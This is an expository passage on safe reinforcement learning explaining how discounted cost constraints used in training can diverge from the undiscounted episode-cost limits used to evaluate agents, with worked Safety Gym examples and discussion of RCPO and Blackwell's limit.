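# Mismatch between the safety constraint an agent is trained on and the one it is judged by

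## What makes up a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a delivery robot should reach its destinations but seldom knock anything over. Researchers write that limit as a constraint, but quite often the learning algorithm uses one constraint while the people who judge the finished agent apply another. An agent can then satisfy the constraint it was trained on and still be judged unsafe.

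At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot, roughly its position and sensor readings) and chooses an action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. A complete run is an episode. Besides the reward, each step has a cost, a non-negative penalty for unsafe behaviour. The plain sum of these costs over an episode is the episode cost.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gave the field its most familiar example. Its Safety Gym environments put simulated robots among hazards and fragile objects and reward them for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing boxes. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The constraint allows an average of at most 25 unsafe steps per episode, so the budget, meaning the largest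 cost allowed, is 25 per episode, or 0.025 per step. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added robots and tasks to this benchmark and kept the budget of 25. *OmniSafe* (2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, also uses 25 as its target. The running example from here on has 1,000 steps per episode, a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a budget of 25.

A budget specifies the desired level of safety directly. An alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from a desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

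### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the reward that policy π collects on average, C(π) is its cost on average, and d is the budget. A task may have several costs, each with its own budget. The definition leaves open how C adds up costs over time. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the discounted cost, C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ], where E is the average over runs, cₜ is the cost at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number below one, so that a cost weighs less the later it comes. Ray and colleagues use the average episode cost, E[Σ cₜ].

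Most algorithms handle the constraint by putting a price on cost. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

in which the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. Training pushes the policy towards a higher L and λ towards a lower one. In practice λ rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it. If reward and cost use the same discount factor, then for any fixed λ what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays r − λc. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) calls such a combined payment the Lagrangian reward.

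Suppose a robot gets 40 chances per episode to cut through a hazard, and each shortcut earns 3 extra units of reward and incurs 2 units of cost. At λ = 1 a shortcut nets 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot takes all 40 and its episode cost is 80. At λ = 2 a shortcut nets 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot takes none. At λ = 1.5 a shortcut nets 0, so the robot is indifferent. The best policy within the budget of 25 takes 12 shortcuts in half of its episodes and 13 in the other half, for an average cost of 12.5 × 2 = 25. A robot that took the same number in every episode would have to stop at 12 and forgo some reward. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that a constrained problem may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy.

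### Four choices in every constraint

A safety constraint combines four choices. The first is what counts as a cost, which could be an unsafe step, a speed above the limit, or the output of a model that has learned to recognise harm. The second is how to combine costs over time. The constraint may use a plain sum, a discounted sum or a long-run average, or it may set a separate limit for each step. The third is how to combine costs across runs, since the same policy produces different runs depending on chance and the starting situation. The constraint may apply to the average run, every run, or the probability of a bad one. The fourth is the threshold, which only has meaning relative to the other three choices. For example, a threshold of 25 is strict for a sum over 1,000 steps but has no effect on a single step that can cost at most 1.

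*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common formulations. The table sorts them by these choices, where P is probability and dₜ is a limit that can vary by step.

| Formulation | Cost signal | Over time | Over chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected cumulative | any cost from 0 to 1 | discounted sum | average | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d |
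| 2. State constraint | 1 in an unsafe state, else 0 | discounted sum | average | as 1, with this cost |
| 3. Joint chance | unsafe state or not | any visit during the episode | probability | P(some state is unsafe) ≤ d |
| 4. Expected per-step | any cost from 0 to 1 | each step separately | average | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| 5. Almost-sure cumulative | any cost from 0 to 1 | discounted sum | every run | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
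| 6. Almost-sure per-step, fixed limit | any cost from 0 to 1 | each step separately | every run | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t |
| 7. Almost-sure per-step, varying limit | any cost from 0 to 1 | each step separately | every run | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

Changing one part of a constraint can change whether a policy satisfies it. A policy whose episode cost is 0 in half of its runs and 40 in the rest has an average cost of 20, which is within the budget of 25, but half of its runs exceed that budget. Starting situations matter too. Safety Gym rearranges the hazards at the start of every episode, and a robot can average 20 across layouts while being nearly always safe in open layouts and regularly unsafe in crowded ones.

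The threshold is the choice with the weakest justification. Ray and colleagues describe it as a number the human designer selects. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for hard constraints, objects that using a positive threshold confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting, and asks for zero cost instead. The objection has some merit, since nothing about a real robot makes 25 collisions acceptable and 26 unacceptable. But zero is hard to reach by these methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, observe that when the threshold is close to zero, the agent often either stops improving or exceeds it anyway.

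### Two constraints and their feasible sets

The training constraint is the limit that the learning algorithm enforces, or penalises the agent for violating. The evaluated constraint is the limit people use to judge whether the finished policy is safe. Each has a feasible set, which contains all the policies that satisfy it.

Published work often defines the constraint by discounted cost and then evaluates policies by episode cost, without noting the change. Ji and colleagues define the feasible set by discounted cost, train with γ = 0.99, and then score every algorithm by its average episode cost against the limit of 25. *CSPO* (2026), an algorithm paper, also defines the feasible set by discounted cost and plots episode cost against the limit. Zhang and colleagues use the name "episodic constraint" for a formula that contains a discount factor. This mismatch doesn't prove that the trained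 policies are unsafe. Its effect depends on how the two feasible sets relate to each other, and there are four possibilities.

The constraint an agent is trained on can be the same as the one it is judged by, which is the appeal of the zero threshold in *SB-TRPO*. A sum of non-negative costs with positive weights is zero only if every cost is zero, so a policy with an expected discounted cost of zero never does anything unsafe, whatever the discount factor.

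A training constraint is conservative if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the evaluated constraint. It reduces the reward the agent can earn but does not make the agent less safe. For example, holding the expected cost of every step to 0.025 guarantees an average episode cost of at most 25, but it also excludes a robot that crosses one hazard for 20 steps and is otherwise careful. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gets a conservative constraint in a different way. Because the effects of actions are not known in advance, its algorithm samples a set of plausible models and enforces a tightened cost limit in all of them at once, so the real limit holds with high probability.

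A training constraint is too loose when it allows every policy that the evaluated constraint allows, plus others. This happens when costs are discounted but the limit stays the same. Weights below one can only shrink a sum, so every policy with an average episode cost within 25 also has a discounted cost within 25, and so do many other policies. A limit of 25 on the average cost is also too loose if the agent is judged on whether every run stays within 25.

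The sets may also overlap only partly, so that each contains policies the other excludes. Someone who notices that the discounted constraint is too loose might lower its budget to 10. With γ = 0.99, that excludes a policy with 20 unsafe steps at the very start, which the judge would accept, and admits one with 100 unsafe steps at the very end, which the judge would reject. Lowering the budget therefore does not by itself ensure that every policy allowed in training would be acceptable to the judge.

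Wachi and colleagues define two related notions for whole types of constraint. Type A is transformable into type B if, for every constraint of type A, some constraint of type B has exactly the same feasible set. Type B is a conservative approximation of type A if, for every constraint of type A, some constraint of type B has a feasible set that lies inside the type A constraint's feasible set. They argue that formulations 1 and 2 are transformable into formulation 4, and formulations 5 and 6 into formulation 7. They also show that an undiscounted limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint, since the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. These definitions only require that a suitable constraint exists, so the constraint in someone's code, with its particular threshold, may not be the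 suitable one.

The transformation into per-step limits also deserves some caution. It limits the cost of each step to the remaining budget. A robot that has spent 22 of its 25 units has 3 left, and its total stays within 25 exactly when no step costs more than what is left. This works for constraints on every run, provided that the robot tracks what it has spent. For constraints on the average, the survey sets each step's limit to the average remaining budget of the policy under test, so the limits change with the policy. A list of limits fixed in advance would not work. Suppose one policy is unsafe in exactly the first 25 steps and another in exactly the last 25. Both meet the budget, so the list must permit a cost of 1 at each of those 50 steps. A policy that is unsafe in all 50 would then also pass, with an episode cost of 50.

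### Why the violations are systematic

Training searches the feasible set of the training constraint for the policy with the most reward. Where unsafe behaviour increases reward, the most rewarding policies are the ones that behave as unsafely as that constraint allows, so a mismatch with the evaluated constraint tends to cause errors on the unsafe side. If training picked a policy from the set at random, the errors would go each way about equally often, and the policy might happen to satisfy the evaluated constraint too.

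Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove part of this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions and a budget on discounted cost, and every policy that maximises reward regardless of cost exceeds the budget. Then every optimal policy within the budget uses all of it. The proof works by mixing two policies. Say the budget is 25, a supposedly optimal policy has a cost of 15 and a reward of 10, and the best unconstrained policy has a cost of 65 and a reward of 30. A policy that divides its behaviour between them 80 to 20 has a cost of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25 and a reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. It is within the budget and has a higher reward than the first policy, so the first policy was not optimal.

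In the running example with a discounted budget of 25, the optimal policy has a discounted cost of exactly 25 under the conditions of the theorem. At most one unit of that cost can come from the first step, and every later unit has a weight below one, so the average episode cost must be above 25. The optimal policy therefore always violates the evaluated constraint under these conditions. If instead some unconstrained optimum already fits within the discounted budget, the training constraint doesn't limit the reward the agent can earn, and nothing in training stops the episode cost from being far too high.

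The argument holds only if unsafe behaviour earns more reward, and in the benchmarks it usually does. Across 18 Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with a constrained version that uses a Lagrange multiplier. The constrained version removed about 97 per cent of the cost above the limit but kept only 24 per cent of the reward. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, where a four-legged robot should run fast but not too fast, Ji and colleagues found that the same change cut the episode cost from 944 to 5 and the reward from 5,900 to 3,222. One exception is a box-pushing task in the same benchmark, where a constrained algorithm earned 5.3 times PPO's reward at 0.94 times the cost limit, while PPO was at 2.31 times the limit. Where safe behaviour is also the most rewarding, a loose training constraint may do no damage.

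Real training also falls short of the optimum. Fan and colleagues point out that gradient methods often settle well inside the budget, and their theorem applies to neural networks only if the network can represent an optimal policy. On a simple goal-reaching task, the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested finished between 0.73 and 1.50 times the limit. Variation this large can hide a mismatch or look like one, so a single violation on a benchmark is weak evidence either way. Better optimisation reduces the variation but makes the mismatch worse, because it brings the policy closer to the optimum for the wrong constraint.

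### Why training uses a different constraint

Given all this, one may wonder why people do not simply train on the constraint they care about. The main reason is the Bellman recursion. Write V(s) for the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = E[c + γV(s′)],

where c is the cost of the present step and s′ is the next state. The whole future thus reduces to one step and an estimate of what follows. A cost critic, the part of the algorithm that learns to predict future cost, depends on this. After every step it can move its estimate for s towards c + γV(s′), without waiting for the episode to end.

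The recursion does not require discounting. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) uses plain sums over a fixed number of steps, which obey the same recursion with γ = 1. The value then depends on how many steps remain, so the critic has to learn a different function for each step or take the time as an input. With discounting, one function of the state is enough, and it stays finite even if the task has no end. For example, if the cost is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is at most 100. For some questions, discounting provides this convenience without changing the answer. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent can reach a safe base without a violation on the way. Its discounted Bellman equation has a single bounded solution, and discounting does not change the set of situations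 from which a given policy has some chance of success.

Many evaluated constraints do not fit the recursion. One example is the probability that the episode cost exceeds 25. A robot next to a hazard is much closer to that threshold if it has already accumulated 24 units of cost than if it has accumulated 2, but the state is the same in both cases unless it includes the cost so far. Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles and the conditional value at risk (CVaR, here the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes) are also not known to fit a recursion of this kind. They also prove that, for plain sums over a fixed horizon, step-by-step planning can exactly optimise only the ordinary average and a related family of exponential averages.

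Another reason is that engineers now speed up training by running many copies of a simulated environment in parallel and updating the policy after a short stretch of each. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) explains that the algorithm then learns from fragments of episodes, although the constraint applies to the cost of a full episode. Lim and Yoo start the copies at staggered times so that the fragments cover every phase of an episode, and they estimate the full episode cost from these fragments.

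## How discounting hides late costs

Many algorithms discount costs, while the people who judge the result count them in full. In the running example, with steps numbered from 0 to 999 and γ = 0.99, a cost in the first step has a weight of 1. The weight falls to one half after 69 steps, to 0.37 after 100, and to about 0.007 after 500, so an unsafe step halfway through the episode counts for about 150 times less than one at the start.

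Over an episode of T steps the weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which is about 100 here. The first 100 steps account for 63 of those 100 units, and the last 500 steps for only 0.65. A robot that is unsafe throughout the second half of the episode therefore adds 500 to its episode cost and 0.65 to its discounted cost. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the point after which the future hardly matters. With a cost of at most 1 per step, everything from step 459 onwards adds less than 1 to the discounted cost, even if the run never ends.

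### Setting a discounted budget

The easiest choice is to keep the limit of 25 and apply it to the discounted cost. Suppose the robot has the same probability p of being unsafe at every step. Its discounted cost is about 100p and its episode cost is 1,000p, so the constraint allows p = 0.25 and an episode cost of about 250, ten times the limit used to judge the robot. The episode cost can be even higher if the unsafe steps come late. A robot that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe in all the others has a discounted cost just under 25 and an episode cost of 862.

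A better choice is to shrink the budget in proportion to the weights:

discounted budget = 25 × (1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T) ≈ 25 × 100/1,000 = 2.5.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula and states that it assumes a violation is equally likely at every step. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) makes the same assumption but drops the γᵀ, which is negligible in long episodes. The paper's limit of one dangerous step in ten becomes a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) also divides a per-step limit by 1 − γ, for a task with no end.

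The conversion is exact when the expected cost is the same at every step. Otherwise, the converted limit can be too strict or too lenient, as the following policies show.

| Behaviour | Episode cost | Discounted cost | Discounted budget of 25 | Rescaled budget of 2.5 | Judge's budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of a cost at every step | 25 | 2.5 | passes | passes | passes |
| 25% chance of a cost at every step | 250 | 25 | passes | fails | fails |
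| Unsafe in the first three steps only | 3 | 2.97 | passes | fails | passes |
| Unsafe at every step from 400 on | 600 | 1.79 | passes | passes | fails |
| Unsafe at every step from 138 on | 862 | 24.98 | passes | fails | fails |

If the budget stays at 25, the training constraint is too loose. If the budget is rescaled, each constraint accepts some policies that the other rejects. The training constraint then rules out the robot that is unsafe three times at the start but allows the one that is unsafe 600 times later on. No other positive discounted budget makes the two feasible sets equal, because a policy's discounted cost depends on when its costs occur and its episode cost does not.

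### A budget that guarantees the limit

There is a discounted budget low enough to be conservative. The smallest weight in the episode belongs to the last step and equals γᵀ⁻¹, so every cost is at most γ^−(T−1) times its discounted value. Adding up the steps gives

episode cost ≤ γ^−(T−1) × discounted cost.

For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the factor is about 23,000. To guarantee an episode cost of at most 25, the discounted budget would have to be 25/23,000, or about 0.0011. A robot that is certain to be unsafe just once would exceed this budget unless the unsafe step came at step 679 or later. Conversely, the inequality implies that meeting the rescaled budget of 2.5 limits the robot to at most 57,000 unsafe steps per episode. That bound is correct but useless at this length and discount factor, since the episode has only 1,000 steps.

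The same inequality can be quite informative over shorter episodes. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) apply it to a limit δ on the probability that a robot leaves its safe region during an episode. They spread δ evenly over the steps, which again amounts to the rescaled budget, and prove that the real probability is at most δ times the average of γ^−t over the episode. With δ at 5 per cent and γ = 0.99, this bound is 8.6 per cent for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is far above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative. Dividing the budget by the same average restores the exact guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. Mestres and colleagues still kept γ below one because, combined with a smoothed cost, it worked better in their experiments.

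Limiting the cost from later points in the run, as well as from the start, does much more. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a model with a limit on the discounted cost still to come after every history that the agent can reach. Late harm has nowhere to hide under such a limit, because every step is close to the start of some remaining stretch. The gain is easy to calculate for the running example. Let Vₜ be the expected discounted cost from step t onwards. The expected cost of step t alone is Vₜ − γVₜ₊₁, and summing this over the episode gives

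episode cost = V₀ + (1 − γ)(V₁ + V₂ + … + V₉₉₉).

If no Vₜ exceeds b, the episode cost is at most b × (1 + 0.01 × 999), or about 11b. Limiting every Vₜ to 2.27 therefore guarantees an episode cost of at most 25, whereas a limit applied only at the start had to be 0.0011 to give the same guarantee. The constraint is still conservative, because it excludes a robot that is sure to be unsafe for three steps in a row at any point, even if it is safe for the rest of the episode.

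### Why harm might come late

Crossing feasible sets do not by themselves show that a trained agent will be unsafe late in the episode, because algorithms usually discount reward as well as cost. A shortcut that earns 3 units of reward and incurs 2 units of cost has a net value of (3 − 2λ)γᵗ at step t, so the sign of that value does not depend on t. If shortcuts are equally available throughout the episode, an agent that discounts reward and cost at the same rate gains nothing by saving its unsafe steps for the end.

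Discounting hides costs that come long after the reward. Suppose an action earns 3 units of reward at once and leads to 100 unsafe steps that begin 500 steps later. When the robot chooses, the discounted cost of those steps is 0.42. At λ = 2, a penalty weight at which the robot refuses every ordinary shortcut, the action nets 3 − 0.83 = 2.17, so the robot takes it. Without discounting, the action would net 3 − 200 = −197.

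Harm can also come late because the task gets more dangerous. Imagine a delivery robot that spends 400 steps in an empty corridor and then enters a crowded hall. Its choices may be no more short-sighted in the hall than in the corridor, but harm in the hall adds very little to the discounted cost measured from the start of the episode. The Lagrange multiplier λ responds to that discounted cost, so it stays low and the robot keeps acting unsafely in the hall.

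Where neither condition holds, the rescaled budget may work well. Liu and colleagues trained with it at γ = 0.99 on five simulated driving and navigation tasks, then judged the policies by undiscounted episode cost. Over the last fifth of training, even the upper quartile of their algorithm's episode cost was below the target. They had shortened the episodes, which makes discounting matter less, and had fixed the layout of goals and obstacles in some tasks. Even so, the result is decent evidence for the conversion on tasks of that kind, though not on tasks with a crowded hall at the end.

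### When the two constraints agree

A budget of zero removes the problem, because discounting shrinks a cost but never reduces it to zero, so any cost exceeds the budget. This holds only if costs are never negative. Otherwise a robot could offset a collision with negative costs for safe steps.

The constraints used in training and evaluation can differ greatly even when the budget is close to zero. A discounted budget of 0.01 still allows 119 unsafe steps at the end of the running example. Reducing the discounted cost to almost zero in training therefore does not show that the robot is almost always safe.

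The constraints also agree when costs have the same timing under every policy, such as when they are spread evenly or when a single cost comes at the end of a fixed-length episode. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves for rewards that discounting then multiplies every policy's result by the same number, which leaves the best policy unchanged. For costs, the designer would also have to multiply the budget by that number. The proof fails if episodes can end early. Discounting then favours earlier success even when the probability of success is no higher. With costs instead of rewards, it favours later accidents. Delaying an accident by 100 steps cuts its discounted cost from 1 to 0.37, although the accident still happens.

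Over a fixed horizon, the mismatch shrinks as γ approaches one, because all the weights approach one. The next table repeats the calculations for 1,000 steps. Its third column gives the largest number of unsafe steps that the rescaled budget allows when they all come at the end.

| γ | Rescaled budget | Unsafe steps allowed at the end | Budget that guarantees an episode cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
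| 0.99 | 2.5 | 633 | 0.0011 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 42 | 9.2 |
| 0.9999 | 23.8 | 26 | 22.6 |

How much discounting hides late costs depends on how 1/(1 − γ) compares with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, a tenth of the episode, so costs in most of the episode have almost no weight in the discounted total from the start. At γ = 0.9999 it is 10,000 steps, and even the guaranteed budget becomes usable.

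### Blackwell's limit

A task without an end has no episode cost to converge to, and both the total and the discounted cost may grow without limit as γ rises. The natural yardstick is then the long-run average cost per step. A result that Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, credit to David Blackwell's work of 1962 connects it to discounting:

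(1 − γ) × discounted cost → average cost per step, as γ → 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher state the limit for rewards, but the mathematics is the same for any bounded per-step quantity. The limit explains why it is reasonable to divide a per-step budget by 1 − γ, which gives 0.025/0.01 = 2.5 in the running example. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the two sides are equal at every γ if one averages the discounted value over starting states, weighting each by how often the policy visits it in the long run. A robot whose starting state is drawn with those weights has the same expected cost at every step, so this is another form of the even spread. Most robots start in a particular state instead, so the two sides can differ for them.

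Blackwell also showed that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to one, and such a policy also has the best long-run average. A high enough γ therefore makes training and judging agree exactly when only rewards matter, but generally not when there is also a budget. The best policy within a budget often has to mix two behaviours in exact proportions, and the proportions that use up a discounted budget change with γ. At any γ below one, the policy may therefore be slightly over the average budget, although the excess shrinks as γ rises.

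The limit is also uninformative for tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that modeling the end of an episode as an endless stay in a zero-reward state gives every policy a long-run average of zero. A robot that has 600 collisions and then stops would have the same average cost as one that has none.

Setting γ very close to one, such as 0.9999, gives late costs more weight but also makes them harder to learn from. Zhang and Ross note that leading algorithms tend to break down when γ gets too close to one. They also prove that the lower bound on how much each update improves the policy, which underpins Constrained Policy Optimization and a related method, becomes uninformative as γ approaches one. Dewanto and Gallagher give two further reasons. Each round of Bellman updates shrinks the error in the value estimates by a factor of γ, so learning slows as γ rises. The estimates of how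 to change the policy also get noisier, because they depend on more of the future.

### Total and discounted return

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same mismatch for rewards. People want the largest total return, the plain sum of rewards, but training maximises the discounted return. Yin and colleagues derive a three-term upper bound on the total return lost this way. Two terms vanish as the agent's value estimates come to satisfy the discounted Bellman equation. The third does not shrink with better training. It is proportional to L(1 − γ)M, where L is the maximum run length and M is the largest value the estimates can take.

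The upper bound allows for a loss but doesn't prove that one occurs. It also falls more slowly as γ increases than one might expect from its formula. With rewards of at most 1, discounted values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and M has to be large enough to cover them. The product (1 − γ)M therefore stays near 1 until 1/(1 − γ) exceeds the length of the run.

Yin and colleagues construct an environment with a cycle to show that a real loss can occur. From state A, the agent can stay or move to state B, and it loses 1 unit of reward either way. From B, it can return to A and gain γ, or leave and lose 1. Moving to B and leaving at once gives an undiscounted total of −2. Shuttling between A and B loses 1 − γ on every round trip, so the undiscounted total falls without limit. But the discounted return from A is −1 for shuttling and −1 − γ for leaving, so training favours shuttling for ever. They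 conclude that raising γ can be ineffective when an environment has cycles.

The reward for going back in this example is γ itself, so the environment changes with γ. If that reward is fixed at 0.99 and the agent is trained with γ = 0.999, shuttling has a discounted return of about −5.5 and leaving has one of about −2, so the agent leaves. The example therefore shows only that each γ fails in some environment, not that every γ fails in the same one. A designer may still struggle to choose γ, since nobody usually knows in advance how high it has to be.

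The case is stronger for costs, because a single environment shows the problem for every γ below one. Suppose a robot runs forever and chooses at each step whether to do something unsafe, which has a cost of 1. If it does so with probability 25(1 − γ) per step, its expected discounted cost is exactly 25, but its total cost is infinite. Raising γ makes the harm rarer but never makes the total finite. No discounted budget above zero can therefore guarantee that an endless run stays within a limit on total cost. If episodes last at most 1,000 steps, however, L is finite and the gap between discounted and total cost closes as γ approaches one.

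The two repairs Yin and colleagues propose carry over less well. The first gives the end of a run a value of its own, which changes how discounted returns rank runs of different lengths. Every Safety Gym episode has the same length, so a fixed terminal value would add the same amount to each and leave their order unchanged. The second repair adjusts the rewards in recorded runs until discounted return rises with total return. In tests on four simulated control tasks, it clearly improved agents trained at γ = 0.97. In runs of up to 8,000 steps, it mostly did better than raising γ to 0.999, which produced returns so large that the neural networks had trouble fitting them.

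That method preserves the order of the runs but not the scale of the rewards, or even their sign. Order is enough for maximising an objective, which only requires knowing which run is better, but checking a limit of 25 unsafe steps also requires knowing the size of the costs. Even if discounted costs ranked episodes exactly as episode costs do, that ranking would not show whether a policy's average episode cost is within 25.

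### When discounting belongs in the specification

Sometimes the discounted cost is the right thing to limit. Suppose that after every step, something outside the agent's control ends the run with probability 1 − γ. The run is still going at step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected cost of that step is γᵗ times what it would be in a run that always continued. Adding up the steps gives

expected total cost until the random stop = E[Σ γᵗcₜ].

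*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) derives this identity for costs, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) derives it for rewards. At γ = 0.99 the average run lasts 100 steps. The robot that is unsafe from step 400 on is then much less alarming, because only 1.8 per cent of runs get that far. Those runs last about another 100 steps on average, so the average over all runs is about 1.8 unsafe steps. If operators do switch the robot off at this rate, the discounted cost correctly measures expected harm, and a judge who forces every test run to last 1,000 steps is using the wrong constraint.

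Dewanto and Gallagher count such random stops among the cases where γ describes the environment and is not just an algorithmic convenience. Their examples include engine failure and somebody shutting a robot down. They add that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the agent's actions affect the chance of stopping. This is a serious restriction for safety, because crashing makes a robot more likely to stop.

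Their other case is the time value of a payment. If the cost is money and the agent's owner can earn interest, a fine due later is cheaper, and (1 − γ)/γ acts as the interest rate. At γ = 0.99 that rate is about 1 per cent per step, which is plausible if a step is a month or a quarter. If a step is a day, a fine due in a year would count about one fortieth as much as the same fine due today. The argument is much weaker for physical harm, because an injury at step 900 is as severe as the same injury at step 1.

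Anyone who defends a discount factor in this way also needs a reasonably accurate stopping rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows what happens when the rate is constant but unknown. If the designer's beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the probability that the run survives to time t is (β/(β + t))^α, which falls far more slowly than γᵗ. With α = 1 and β = 100, the expected stopping rate is still 1 per cent per step, but the weight at step 500 is 100/600, or 0.17, compared with about 0.007 under ordinary discounting. A designer with these beliefs should therefore give costs at that step about 25 times as much weight.

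If discounted cost is the right specification, people should also judge agents by it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) plots discounted cost against the threshold on Safety Gym tasks, although such a curve doesn't show how many unsafe steps an episode contained. An agent trained on a different but sound specification can still fail the benchmark's test. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents under a constraint on survival and tests them on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the limit of 25 applies to total cost. On a task where a car has to press buttons, a fixed-parameter version of one of its algorithms either exceeded that limit or lost most of its reward. The paper attributes this to survival corresponding poorly to total cost on that task, and argues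 that the result doesn't count against survival as a goal.

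## Discounted gradients combined with an undiscounted budget

A training algorithm does not have to treat cost the same way everywhere. Many programs add up the costs of each finished episode without discounting, and set the Lagrange multiplier λ by comparing that total with the budget. They then improve the policy with a discounted cost critic. After each batch of episodes, λ changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average episode cost − 25)),

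where η is a small step size, and the policy shifts towards actions with a high value of

A_R − λA_C.

The reward advantage A_R is how much more discounted reward an action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The cost advantage A_C is the same difference for discounted cost.

This hybrid solves part of the problem. λ can settle above zero only if the average episode cost is 25, so training cannot settle at an episode cost of 250, which is possible when the limit of 25 applies to discounted cost. The delivery robot that enters a crowded hall after 400 steps also becomes safer, because each collision there now counts in full when λ is updated. Discounting in the critic barely reduces the weight of each collision, because it happens soon after the action that caused it.

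Costs that come long after the action remain a problem. λ multiplies the critic's estimate, so if discounting has shrunk 100 future unsafe steps to 0.42, they count for less than a single unsafe step now, however high λ goes.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) proved a convergence theorem for this hybrid in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, RCPO, can handle constraints that do not fit the Bellman recursion, such as a limit on a robot's average torque or its probability of crashing. It trains the policy on a discounted "guiding" penalty and uses the original constraint to update λ.

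1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program records the reward r and cost c of each step.
2. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for state s towards r − λc + γV(s′), where V(s′) is its estimate for the next state. One critic thus covers reward and cost together.
3. The policy parameters move in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
4. At the end of the episode, λ rises if the original constraint, measured on the complete run without the discounted penalty, exceeds its limit, and falls if it is below.

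The proof relies on the critic learning fastest and λ slowest, so that the critic can settle as if the policy and λ were fixed, and the policy can settle as if λ were fixed. The experiments did not follow this ordering exactly. On the robot tasks, the policy's learning rate was 0.0003 and the critic's was 0.00015, so the policy was nominally faster. λ's learning rate was far lower than both, starting at 0.0000005.

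RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies the original constraint if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies that constraint (Theorem 2 of the paper). A local minimum here is a set of policy parameters at which no small change reduces the discounted cost.

The method depends heavily on this assumption. While the policy breaks the original constraint, λ keeps rising. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward, and the updates reduce the discounted cost until the policy reaches a local minimum. λ can stop rising if that minimum is within the original limit, but otherwise nothing in the algorithm moves the policy elsewhere. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the discounted gradient may be unreliable without the assumption. Their fallback is to estimate the gradient of the original constraint from complete runs, which is noisier because it doesn't use a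 critic.

The paper's example of a case where the assumption holds is a robot with a limit on average torque. A policy that never applies torque has an average and a discounted sum of zero, so it minimises both. The guarantee follows if gradient descent can reach this policy from any starting parameters. Torque suits the argument unusually well because the cost of each step depends only on the action at that step. Reducing torque now reduces both measures, and the robot never has to accept some torque early to avoid more later.

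Even where the theorem applies, it only promises a policy within the limit. It does not promise the most rewarding one.

### A choice between early and late costs

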